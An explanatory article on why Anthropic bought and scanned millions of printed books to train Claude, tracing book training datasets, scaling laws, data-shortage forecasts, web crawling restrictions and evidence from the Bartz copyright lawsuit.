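# Why Anthropic bought physical books to train Claude

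## How books became training data, 2018 to 2022

Anthropic is the American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions). In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and told him to obtain "all the books in the world", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Later that year it began buying printed books in bulk, and it spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a searchable PDF in a permanent digital library, from which Anthropic's engineers chose text for training Claude. Bruggeman (2026), in *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions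 of books. Should you care?*, gives the programme's internal name as Project Panama, which came to light through court filings unsealed in January 2026.

Anthropic could already collect text from the open web for free, and by 2024 it also held millions of books it had downloaded without paying. What developers do with text, and how they had used books until then, helps explain why it went on to buy physical copies.

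### Tokens, epochs and data mixes

A language model reads text as tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and English averages about 1.3 tokens a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model gets a run of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The training software then adjusts the model's internal values so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, wrote the quantity to maximise as

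L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i in the training text, and the sum runs over the whole text. The context window size, k, is the number of earlier tokens the model can use to predict the next one.

A data mix is the set of text sources for a training run, together with the share of the run that each source gets. If a developer adds a novel of 90,000 words, or about 117,000 tokens, to the mix, the model trains on the whole novel once per epoch, or pass through the text. Two epochs should therefore expose the model to the novel twice, but if the collection holds three copies under different file names, the model trains on it six times. Developers guard against this by deduplication, the removal of repeated copies. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Anthropic learned early on that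 training on several copies of one text made a model memorise the text and perform less well. The novel is also an example of curated data, which is text that people have selected, edited or checked, as opposed to pages that a program has gathered from the web in bulk.

### How a book differs from a web page

Books differ from web pages most plainly in length. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an open collection of training text built at the research group EleutherAI. The average web page in the Pile was 4.33 kibibytes (a kibibyte is 1,024 bytes). The average book in Books3, the Pile's largest set of books, was 538 kibibytes, about 124 times as long. At the Pile's average of 0.293 tokens per byte, the page is roughly 1,300 tokens and the book 160,000.

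GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a context window (the text a model can process at once) of 2,048 tokens, which the average web page does not fill. Brown, Mann and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), therefore packed several unrelated documents into one window, with a marker between them. A book of average length fills the same window almost eighty times with continuous prose. Radford and colleagues had chosen books two years earlier because they wanted "long stretches of contiguous text", from which a model could learn to use information from further back. The alternative dataset they mention was about the same size, but its makers had shuffled the sentences, which destroyed the longer structure.

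Early models could not make full use of a book's length. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens held about 1,600 words, perhaps five pages of a paperback, so in training it could not use the first chapter of a novel to predict the last. It could learn from a few pages of sustained argument or plot at a time, which is still more than most web pages offer. Gao and colleagues included Books3 with longer contexts in mind, calling books "invaluable" for research on long-range context and for coherent storytelling.

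Books also have a reputation for being better text than web pages. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as higher in quality and richer in professional terms, colloquialisms and idioms. This is plausible for books from established publishers, since an editor has usually worked through the prose and a specialist has sometimes checked the facts. It is much less certain for self-published e-books, which were the first books OpenAI used.

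Web text, by contrast, needs heavy filtering before it is of much use. Most developers start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues took 45 terabytes of compressed text from it and kept 570 gigabytes. They trained a classifier to tell raw web pages from good writing, using a collection of books among the examples of good writing, so a page was more likely to be kept if it resembled books or other curated text.

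A good deal of book text never reaches the open web at all:

- **Print-only titles.** A book that exists only on paper gives a web crawler nothing to collect until somebody scans it.
- **Books in copyright.** Most are for sale, not free to read. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, collected the details of 411,826 titles on Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. Only 65,556 were free, and the rest would have cost over a million dollars to buy. The large free collections are of old books: the one that Gao and colleagues took from Project Gutenberg, an online library of works out of copyright, stops at 1919.
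- **Academic works behind paywalls.** Medical journals, though not books, give some idea of the proportions. When Gao and colleagues built the Pile, the PubMed database had abstracts for 30 million publications, while its open archive held the full text of fewer than five million.

The collection that OpenAI used to train its first GPT contained about 7,000 books. For comparison, Bandy and Vincent note that the Library of Congress had 23.6 million catalogued books in 2013.

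### Books in the early data mixes

That collection was BookCorpus. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compiled it from free books of more than 20,000 words on Smashwords, for a project that matched film subtitles to passages in novels. In 2018, OpenAI reused it as the only pretraining text for the first GPT and trained on it for 100 epochs.

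Three years later Bandy and Vincent examined the files. BookCorpus nominally contained 11,038 books, but they found only 7,185 different ones. Some 2,930 books occurred more than once, and six of them occurred five times. Over 100 epochs the model would have trained on each of those six books 500 times, unless Radford and colleagues removed the duplicates first. Romance made up 26% of the collection, and there was hardly any nonfiction. The files also contained copyright notices, with 788 instances of a request for readers who had not bought the book to return to Smashwords and buy a copy. Many writers had licensed their work for the reader's "personal enjoyment only".

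For GPT-3, OpenAI moved to a mix of five sources. Filtered Common Crawl supplied 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens available. Two of the other sources were book collections, Books1 with 12 billion tokens and Books2 with 55 billion. Brown and colleagues describe them only as "two internet-based books corpora". If the books in Books2 were about as long as those in Books3, Books2 contained about 340,000 books.

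Books1 is a good case for seeing how a small source gets more than its natural share. It held 12 of the 499 billion tokens, or 2.4%. The training run was 300 billion tokens long. Had OpenAI sampled every source in proportion to its size, the run would have drawn 7.2 billion tokens from Books1, and the model would have read about 60% of the collection once. OpenAI gave Books1 a share of 8% instead. The number of epochs follows from a simple formula:

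epochs = share of the mix × length of the run ÷ size of the source

Books1 supplied 8% of the run's 300 billion tokens, or 24 billion. It contained only 12 billion, so the run went through it about twice. (Brown and colleagues give 1.9 times, because the 8% is rounded.) They sampled the sources they considered better more often, and accepted "a small amount of overfitting in exchange for higher quality training data". Overfitting means that a model learns its particular training texts at the expense of general patterns.

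Books2 also made up 8% of the training mix, although it was more than four times as large as the other book collection. That was below its natural share of 11%, and the model was trained on less than half of it. So OpenAI favoured only one of its two book collections, along with Wikipedia and a set of web pages chosen through people's links.

The Pile included Books3, a collection of fiction and nonfiction that the programmer Shawn Presser had made from the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. At 101 gibibytes (a gibibyte is a little over a billion bytes), it was much larger than the Pile's collections of free books. Gao and colleagues set Books3 to 1.5 epochs, or one and a half passes through the text. They repeated most of their sources, so Books3 still made up about the same share of the final mix (12.1%) as of the raw text (12.2%).

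DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave books a much larger share of its training data than GPT-3's mix or the Pile did. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's researchers compared seven mixes for the model Gopher and chose one that was about 30% books.

Meta released the first LLaMA models in early 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) combined Books3 with books from Project Gutenberg and dropped any book that overlapped with another by more than 90%. That left 85 gigabytes, under 2% of the stored text. Books made up 4.5% of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train the largest models, which meant 2.23 passes through the books, compared with about one or less for all the other data except Wikipedia. Touvron and colleagues suspected that 4.5% was still too little and had lowered LLaMA's score on a test of general knowledge. They also listed Books3 as publicly available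 data, which was true in the sense that anyone could download it.

The table sets these mixes side by side. The share by size is a calculation from the published sizes.

| Training data | Books | Size | Share by size | Share of the mix | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT (2018) | BookCorpus | 985 million words | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Books1 | 12 billion tokens | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
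| GPT-3 (2020) | Books2 | 55 billion tokens | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| The Pile (2021) | Books3 | 101 GiB | 12.2% | 12.1% | 1.5 |
| The Pile (2021) | Project Gutenberg | 10.9 GiB | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5 |
| The Pile (2021) | BookCorpus2, an enlarged BookCorpus | 6.3 GiB | 0.8% | 0.75% | 1.5 |
| LLaMA (2023) | Books3 and Project Gutenberg | 85 GB | 1.8% | 4.5% | 2.23 |

These figures describe older models and are a poor guide to those of 2026. Nobody outside the companies can compile the same table for current versions of Claude or GPT. Touvron and colleagues already complained in 2023 that most models relied on data that was private or barely documented, with entries such as "Books – 2TB".

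Companies have since become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the questions and the addition of some secretive companies, but the index also found companies withholding facts they had once published. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta, which had published LLaMA's full data mix, fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025.

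A new California law has so far done little to reveal which datasets developers use. AB 2013 requires developers to publish documentation of their training data, including its sources, from 1 January 2026, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted something by the deadline, although the law sets no specific penalty for failing to. Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), found that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's posting identified the specific datasets used.

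When a developer doesn't disclose which books it trained a model on, outsiders have to infer them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested whether 13 models could reproduce random passages from Books3, drawn 40,000 at a time. Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia were already known to have trained on Books3. The paper concluded from its experiments that DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had trained on at least parts of some of the same books. Unlike these models, Claude can't be downloaded, and what the public knows about its books comes mainly from a lawsuit. Even that information is incomplete. Anthropic gave the opposing side a spreadsheet showing the composition of its data mixes, then took it back in April 2025.

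### Anthropic's downloads, 2021 and 2022

Some of Anthropic's founders knew these data mixes firsthand. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, credits Ben Mann and Alec Radford with collecting, filtering and deduplicating the model's training data, and Dario Amodei with designing and leading the research. Mann and Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which started in January 2021 with Amodei as chief executive.

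In January or February 2021, soon after Anthropic was founded, Mann downloaded the company's first books, a collection of 196,640 titles called Books3. The US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its fair-use order that he knew the copies were pirated. Books3 was convenient because it came as plain text, with file names that mostly identified the books.

It was also small compared with other pirate collections. In June 2021 Mann turned to Library Genesis, or LibGen, a shadow library (a website or file collection that offers copyrighted books without permission). The authorities were shutting down centralised pirate sites at the time, so he used BitTorrent, a protocol for copying files directly from other users' computers. He downloaded at least five million books as e-book files and PDFs. Anthropic also downloaded a catalogue of titles, authors and ISBNs (standard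 numbers that identify published books).

Anthropic made a third download in July 2022, from the Pirate Library Mirror. The mirror was a copy of Z-Library, which other pirates had built by copying and enlarging LibGen. When Mann saw that the mirror was ready to download, he wrote to colleagues "[J]ust in time!", and one replied "zlibrary my beloved", according to the class-certification order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's engineers compared the mirror's seven million books with the five million they already had from LibGen, and downloaded only the two million or more that appeared to be new.

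The total of more than seven million includes duplicates, so the number of different books is lower. Anthropic's expert witness looked for 82 popular titles and found between 65 and 78 of them in each of the three collections. Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* was in all three, so the engineers' comparison had missed at least some duplicates. Neither side in the lawsuit worked out the full overlap, though one estimate of damages assumed five million separate works.

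Even so, LibGen was much larger than Books3. Books3 contains roughly 32 billion tokens, at the Pile's average number of tokens per byte. Five million books of the same average length would contain about 800 billion, more than two and a half times as many as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. This estimate is rough because LibGen's books may not resemble those in Books3, but the difference in size may explain why an engineer who had worked with Books1 and Books2 would want LibGen.

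The judge wrote that Anthropic had "many places from which" it could have bought the books, but preferred to steal them to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". He was ruling on a motion by Anthropic, so he had to draw factual inferences in the plaintiffs' favour. Amodei was complaining about the time and trouble of negotiating and purchasing, which has no bearing on whether pirated text is better for training than the same text from a shop. His complaint is also consistent with the order of events, since Anthropic was a few weeks old when it took the collection that was quickest to download, and it moved on to larger ones as it grew. The downloads later led to a lawsuit that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note.

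Anthropic trained on only part of what it had taken. Its engineers browsed the files and catalogues to see the books' languages and subjects, and whether their authors were famous. They copied subsets of each collection into data mixes for different models, removed headers, footers and page numbers, and turned the remaining text into tokens. Then they compared the results of using more, fewer or different books. The company planned to "store everything forever", so it kept the books they left out in its library.

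## Why developers feared a shortage of text, 2022 to 2024

In March 2022, between Anthropic's second and third downloads of pirated books, DeepMind researchers sharply raised estimates of how much text a model needs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the largest language models of the time had trained on far too little text for their size. Correcting this would take several times as much text, and developers would need still more each time they increased computing power. By the end of the year, other researchers had forecast when the supply of text would run out.

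### How the need for text grows

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The main cost of a training run is its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Each token takes about six operations per parameter:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model has to train it on less text.

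Before 2022 most developers used extra compute mainly to train larger models. They followed a 2020 paper that the physicist Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, wrote with Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI. Kaplan's team recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 and Gopher both trained on about 300 billion tokens, although Gopher was 60% larger.

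Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute at nine different levels, trained models of many sizes at each level and noted which size ended with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The best model size and the best amount of text each grew roughly with the square root of the compute. Two other ways of analysing the runs gave similar answers. Hoffmann's team traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to how the earlier work had assessed short runs. Training software usually makes smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as a run goes on, and Kaplan's team had estimated the results of short runs from the middle of longer ones, before the adjustments had shrunk.

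To test the new rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Developers adopted 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb. GPT-3 had trained on fewer than two.

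The ratio makes it easy to work out how much text a given budget calls for. If D is 20 times N, the formula above becomes C = 0.3 × D², and therefore

D = √(C ÷ 0.3)

The calculation gives 1.4 trillion tokens for the 5.76 × 10²³ operations used to train Gopher. The table extends it to larger compute budgets and converts the token counts into numbers of books, at 160,000 tokens per book, the average length in Books3.

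| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Equivalent in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's budget | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion | 8.7 million |
| 10 times as much | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 27 million |
| 100 times as much | 690 billion | 14 trillion | 87 million |
| 10,000 times as much | 6.9 trillion | 140 trillion | 870 million |

Under the new rule, a developer with a hundred times as much compute would need ten times as much text, compared with about three times as much under the 2020 rule.

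Amodei and Midha (2023) discussed how much larger models could get in *Improving AI*, a September interview. Amodei explained that multiplying compute by n means multiplying data by the square root of n. He said the most expensive models cost about $100 million and thought that might reach $10 billion in 2025, while chips also got faster. By this rule, that hundredfold rise in spending would require at least ten times as much text within two years.

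A developer short of text can still enlarge the model, but the benefit runs out. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss to this equation:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because no model can predict text exactly. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so if the amount of text stays fixed, the loss can't fall below E plus the third term.

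The evidence for the exact ratio was thinner than its later fame suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and all their runs used less than one epoch of data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, also disputed the original paper's confidence intervals.

Also, the ratio of 20 minimises only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately go far beyond that ratio, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run for customers. This practice, called overtraining, further increases the demand for text.

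### The forecast of 2022

In October 2022, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text in existence. Most of the researchers worked at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They used "running out" to mean that the largest datasets would contain all the suitable text there was.

They projected demand in two ways. First, they extended the historical trend, in which language datasets doubled about every 16 months and the largest had reached two trillion words. Second, they forecast how much compute developers could afford and applied the square-root rule.

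Supply was harder to estimate. They defined high-quality text as text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, the scrutiny of Wikipedia's editors or, for a web page, the approval of many readers. They then looked at three existing data mixes, including the Pile. Books made up 15–20% of these mixes, scientific papers 10–20%, and text from the web about half. For three of the ingredients they estimated how much existed in digital form:

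- **Books:** 620 billion to 1.8 trillion words. Amazon's Kindle store had 12 million e-books and the Internet Archive's digital library had 20 million books, so they assumed 10 to 30 million in all, at 100,000 words each. They averaged this with an estimate based on how many books publishers bring out each year.
- **Scientific papers:** 600 billion to one trillion words, from up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words.
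- **Computer code:** the equivalent of 320 billion to 4.2 trillion words.

Books, papers and code made up 30–50% of a typical high-quality mix. Scaling up from that share gave an estimated total stock of about nine trillion words, or 12 trillion tokens, with a range from half to nearly twice that. The stock was expected to grow by 4–5% a year.

Nine trillion words was only four and a half times the size of the largest dataset. At one doubling every 16 months, datasets would grow that much in just under three years. The full simulations gave somewhat earlier dates. The median was mid-2024 based on the historical trend and early 2024 based on the compute forecast. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. Lower-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, would last until between 2030 and 2050.

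Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate of supply depended on some rough guesses. They called some of their sources on book publishing unreliable. They also assumed that developers would keep using roughly the same mix of books, papers and web pages, which developers did out of habit rather than technical need. They wrote that the forecast could fail for several reasons, including synthetic data (text that a model writes), better methods of finding good text, and an error in the scaling laws, which had already needed one correction.

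They guessed that only 2–20% of published books existed in digital form. If so, at least four books in five were available only on paper. Anthropic's five million files from LibGen, even with some duplicates, may have been between a sixth and a half of all digital books. Having collected so many, Anthropic could expect most of the remaining books to be available only on paper.

### Reading the same text again

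The forecast assumed that each text was useful only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains on the same text repeatedly. They trained about 400 models, with up to nine billion parameters, for one to 1,500 epochs.

In one comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters once on 178 billion different tokens. They trained an identical model four times on a quarter of that text, so both runs were the same length. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They also tested models on a set of language tasks and found no significant difference in scores for up to about four passes through the same text.

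Beyond that, each repetition was worth less than the one before. They described the decline with a formula for the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. R* is a constant that determines how quickly repeated text loses its value, and it was about 15 in the experiments. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of books. Four epochs are worth about 370 billion tokens of new text, which is close to the 400 billion the model processes. Sixteen epochs are worth about 1,050 billion, and forty about 1,490 billion. No amount of repetition can make the books worth more than 1,600 billion. In practice the ceiling may be lower, since the loss of some models began to rise partway through a run of 44 epochs.

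Muennighoff and colleagues also found that they could replace up to half of the natural-language text with computer code without lowering scores on language tasks. Doubling the data with code and then training on it for four epochs would give a developer eight times as many useful tokens.

These results apply when a developer repeats the whole dataset. Repeating a small part of it many times can do more harm. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Danny Hernandez and others at Anthropic, in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. This limits how far a developer can make up for a shortage of books by repeating them to raise their share of the training mix. The experiment also gave Anthropic a reason to prefer new books to extra passes through old ones.

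### The revised forecast of 2024

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published an updated forecast. They estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly thirty times their earlier figure, and moved the year it would likely run out from 2024 to 2028.

| | 2022 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | Web pages and curated text in about equal parts | Includes far more web text, after careful filtering |
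| Use of each text | One epoch | Several epochs |
| Stock | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens (range 100 to 1,000 trillion) |
| Full use of the stock | Median 2024 | Around 2028 (range 2026 to 2032) |

Two findings account for most of the change. Experiments in 2023 had shown that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections. Because the web is much larger than the supply of books and papers, this finding increased the estimate fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues' work on repetition increased it by a further factor of two to five.

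The new date depended on developers following the Chinchilla ratio. If they used five times as much text per parameter, the stock would run out in 2027, and with a hundred times as much, it would run out in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that training on far more text than the ratio called for could be the most profitable choice. Meta had already used about ten times the Chinchilla ratio for its Llama 3-70B model.

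Demand was also growing quickly. In *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*, an Associated Press report, O'Brien (2024) cited Epoch's estimates that training compute had grown about fourfold a year and training text about 2.5-fold. Under the square-root rule, fourfold growth in compute would have required only twice as much text each year.

With demand growing at that rate, even an enormous new source of text would delay the shortage only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social media contained around two quadrillion tokens, and that training on them would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half.

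Buying five million printed books, or about 800 billion tokens, could not have done much about a worldwide shortage of text. Under the 2022 assumptions, the books would have added 7% to the stock of high-quality text and postponed its exhaustion by about six weeks. Under the 2024 assumptions, even with four epochs, they would have added 1% and postponed it by about four days.

Epoch was estimating how much text existed, but no developer had access to all of it. Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic had no comparable store of its own, so 800 billion tokens of edited prose could be a substantial addition. When Anthropic hired Turvey in February 2024, the published estimate was still that high-quality text would run out that year or the next. The revised forecast came out four months later.

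### Websites close their doors

Both of Epoch's forecasts counted text that developers could reach on the public web. In mid-2023, website owners began to withdraw permission to collect it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured the change for the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that studies where training data comes from.

"Consent in Crisis", a 2024 paper, examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used collections of training text: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most tokens, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. For each domain, the study tracked the terms of service and robots.txt month by month from January 2016 to April 2024, using old copies from an internet archive. Robots.txt is a file in which a site's owner lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) that should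 stay away.

In April 2023, under 3% of the text from the largest domains was off limits to at least one major AI or archiving organisation. By April 2024, that share had risen to between 20% and 33%, depending on the collection. Across all domains in the three collections, it rose from about 1% to 5–7% over the same year. News sites changed most. Nearly 45% of the tokens from large news sites were fully restricted by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier.

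These figures overstate the effect on any one company, because a site counted as restricted if it blocked even one of the crawlers. In the largest C4 domains, OpenAI's crawlers faced restrictions on 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic's on 13.3%, Google's AI crawler on 9.8% and Meta's on 4.1%. Longpre and colleagues suspected that many site owners had not heard of the smaller companies' crawlers or had not kept their lists up to date. About 4.5% of sites had tried to block Anthropic under names that the company said it didn't use, but had not blocked its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

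Robots.txt is a request with no legal force of its own, and crawlers can ignore it. Publishers had accused several AI companies of doing so. Terms of service have more legal weight, and 45–55% of the tokens in the three collections came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or the use of the text, but most crawlers ignore these terms. New restrictions also don't affect copies of pages that developers already have. The restrictions therefore mainly affected new text and companies that chose to respect them.

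Longpre and colleagues also compared the text available on the web with what people ask chatbots for. In a sample of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, more than 30% of requests were for creative writing such as stories, role-play or poetry. The largest domains in C4 contained little creative writing, and news sites alone supplied nearly 40% of their tokens. The conversations came from a website popular with programmers, so they may not be typical. If the pattern holds more widely, developers would have a reason to want novels even if text were not scarce.

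### How companies looked for more text

Some companies had run short of text well before the forecasts appeared. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (Metz et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation published on 6 April 2024, drew on interviews with employees and recordings of internal meetings.

According to eight people who knew the company, OpenAI had used up its supplies of good English text by late 2021. Its researchers built a speech-recognition program called Whisper and used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos, although some employees worried that this broke YouTube's rules. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the transcripts. Google also trained models on YouTube transcripts, and in 2023 it broadened its privacy policy, partly so that it could use public Google Docs and restaurant reviews in more of its AI products.

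A million hours of video contains about 12 billion tokens of speech, at the 9,000 spoken words an hour that Villalobos and colleagues use. That is the size of Books1, the smaller of GPT-3's book collections, and less than 1% of what Chinchilla trained on. About 75,000 books would contain as much. OpenAI's willingness to take a legal risk for this amount suggests that it wanted conversational speech in particular, that good text had become very scarce, or both.

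In March and April 2023, managers, engineers and lawyers at Meta met almost daily to discuss how to get more data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at the company, told executives that his team had used almost every English-language book, essay, poem and news article available on the internet. Nick Grudin, a vice president, said that what kept Meta behind ChatGPT was "literally just data volume". Some proposed paying $10 a book for full rights to new titles. The group also discussed buying Simon & Schuster, the publisher of Stephen King, to obtain long works.

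Al-Dahle probably meant books that were easy to download without paying. He can hardly have meant every digital book in existence. Meta had trained its LLaMA models, released a few weeks earlier, on 85 gigabytes of books, or about 150,000 at the average length in Books3. His team may have collected many more since then, but Villalobos and colleagues thought there were at least ten million.

At $10 each, five million books would cost $50 million, about half of what Amodei said that year it cost to train one of the most expensive models. Meta could afford that. Its executives objected mainly to the time it would take to negotiate with publishers, artists and news organisations. They decided to rely on fair use instead, citing a 2015 court decision that had allowed Google to scan books for a searchable database. Their complaint resembles Amodei's remark about a "legal/practice/business slog".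 In both cases the obstacle was getting permission, and there was no sign that the books were hard to find.

Metz also reported that AI researchers prized published books and articles above other data because professionals had written and edited them carefully. This fits Meta's interest in a publisher, since a company that only wanted as many tokens as possible could have got them more cheaply elsewhere.

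### Public warnings and doubts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in May 2023 that the usable data on the internet "will run out". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, gave the best-known warning at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He argued that computing power was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reported that he compared training data to fossil fuel and said AI had reached "peak data". He expected pretraining in its existing form to end, and AI agents and synthetic data to take its place.

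Low (2024) noted that Sutskever still thought existing data could take AI further, so his position was milder than the phrase suggests. He also treated the internet as the whole supply of data, which leaves out unscanned books.

Other people doubted that a shortage would matter much. Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, told O'Brien that developers did not necessarily need larger and larger models, since they could train smaller ones for particular tasks. But he was wary of synthetic data, and compared training on a model's output to photocopying a photocopy. Altman was more hopeful about synthetic data, though he thought it would be strange if the best way to train a model was to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. Jones (2024), in a December feature for *Nature*, quoted the view that nobody at the large AI companies was panicking.

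Villalobos and colleagues were fairly optimistic by 2024. They estimated that better training methods were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly by making better use of data. They also expected developers to find other sources before public text ran out. But Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecast's researchers, still described the situation to O'Brien as "a serious bottleneck", because developers would no longer be able to enlarge their models efficiently.

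Amodei was among those who doubted that a shortage of data would stop AI models from improving. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he named a shortage as one practical possibility and said that on a naive view "we're not that far from running out of data", but he guessed that data "will not be a blocker". According to a summary by the Marketing AI Institute, in late 2024 he still saw no obstacle to further scaling and expected synthetic data and better reasoning to help, though he admitted that he could be wrong.

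These were public remarks by the head of a company that depended on investors, so Anthropic's internal documents are better evidence of what it feared. Amodei also gave only vague reasons, telling Patel that there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, but that he shouldn't go into the details. By then, Anthropic's library held more than seven million pirated copies of books.

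## The reasons in Anthropic's own documents, 2023 to 2024

In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. Lawyers on both sides filed Anthropic's internal emails, memos and Slack messages as exhibits, and at first kept much of the material secret. Judge William Alsup quoted some of the exhibits in his two 2025 orders, on fair use and class certification. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, ruled on the remaining requests for secrecy and gave the lawyers until 21 January to file public versions. According to Newsroom Panama's *Anthropic’s Secret Operation to Buy, Scan, and Destroy Books*, the Washington Post examined more than 4,000 pages of the court documents. Most other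 press accounts rely on the Post.

Quotations in the judges' orders are more reliable than those in second-hand press reports, because a judge gives the exhibit and page number and the other side can dispute them. Press reports sometimes disagree. Landymore wrote in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* that Anthropic's leaders saw books as "essential" to training, while Newsroom Panama attributes the word to internal Meta emails.

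### The documents in date order

The earliest dated statement of motive comes from press reporting on an internal document from January 2023, in which one of Anthropic's co-founders wrote that books could teach a model "how to write well", as opposed to "low quality internet speak". Landymore quotes both phrases and Newsroom Panama gives the date, but neither names the co-founder. This was before Anthropic released Claude to the public and a year before it hired Turvey. The co-founder was giving a reason to train on books rather than to buy them, since Anthropic already had more than seven million pirated files.

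Two internal forecasts, both exhibits that Martínez-Olguín described in her order, may be about as old. One is a memo from 2023 or earlier, when Anthropic's data team had four people, and discusses strategy in broad terms. The other is an undated financial forecast with a bullet point on "Data quality". She refused to let Anthropic black out the bullet point, for the same reason she had refused to hide an employee's statement that books are better than web content.

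The phrase "an editor would approve of" comes from an undated exhibit that Alsup quoted in the fair-use order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. According to Alsup, Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly for its data mixes because customers wanted Claude to write as accurately and compellingly as such authors do. It wanted well-organised facts, captivating stories and, above all, "good writing" that would satisfy an editor. Apart from the short quotations, this is Alsup's summary rather than Anthropic's wording, and for that motion he accepted the plaintiffs' view of why Anthropic had chosen their books. The plaintiffs had good reason to stress style, since copyright protects creative expression more strongly than facts.

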